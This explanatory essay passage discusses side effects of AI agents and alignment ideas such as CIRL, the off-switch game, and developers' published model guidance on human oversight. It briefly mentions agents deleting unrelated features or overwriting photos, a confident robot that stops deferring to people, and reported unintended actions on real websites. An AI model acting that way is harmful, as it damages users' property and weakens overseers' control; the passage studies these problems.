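Side effects have since become an everyday problem for people who use AI agents. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists examples from agents that can browse, spend money and run code. An agent that fixes a bug may remove an unrelated feature, and one with access to a computer may overwrite family photos.

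Their remedy is better communication, which should let users catch misunderstandings before the agent does something irrevocable. Some of the twelve challenges they describe concern what the user has to convey to the agent, including her goals and preferences. Others concern what the agent has to convey to her so that she can predict and check its behavior. The first group shares much with CIRL, and the second with goal transparency. But the communication mostly takes place in ordinary language. The agent doesn't have to solve a game, and it isn't trained to choose a route that reveals its goal.

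Developers' general guidance for their models has a similar relationship to the 2016 ideas. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Inverse reward design similarly treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The robot in the off-switch game also accepts oversight because it may be wrong about what people want.

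These principles cover much more than side effects and only loosely resemble CIRL. In the CIRL game, the robot defers because it is uncertain, and it stops deferring once it becomes confident enough. Anthropic asks its models to respect oversight as a priority in its own right, whether or not they calculate that oversight is worthwhile. This avoids one weakness of the game, which is that a confident robot with a bad model of people won't ask about the vase. But it also gives up the game's main attraction, a proof that a well-informed agent would choose to behave this way.

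Written guidance doesn't guarantee how a model will act. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose bringing back the cooperative game by training language models in conversations where one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests, some of which the user can't see either. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed. If the tests also covered features unrelated to the request, it would have a reason to leave those features working, but someone would still have to write the tests.
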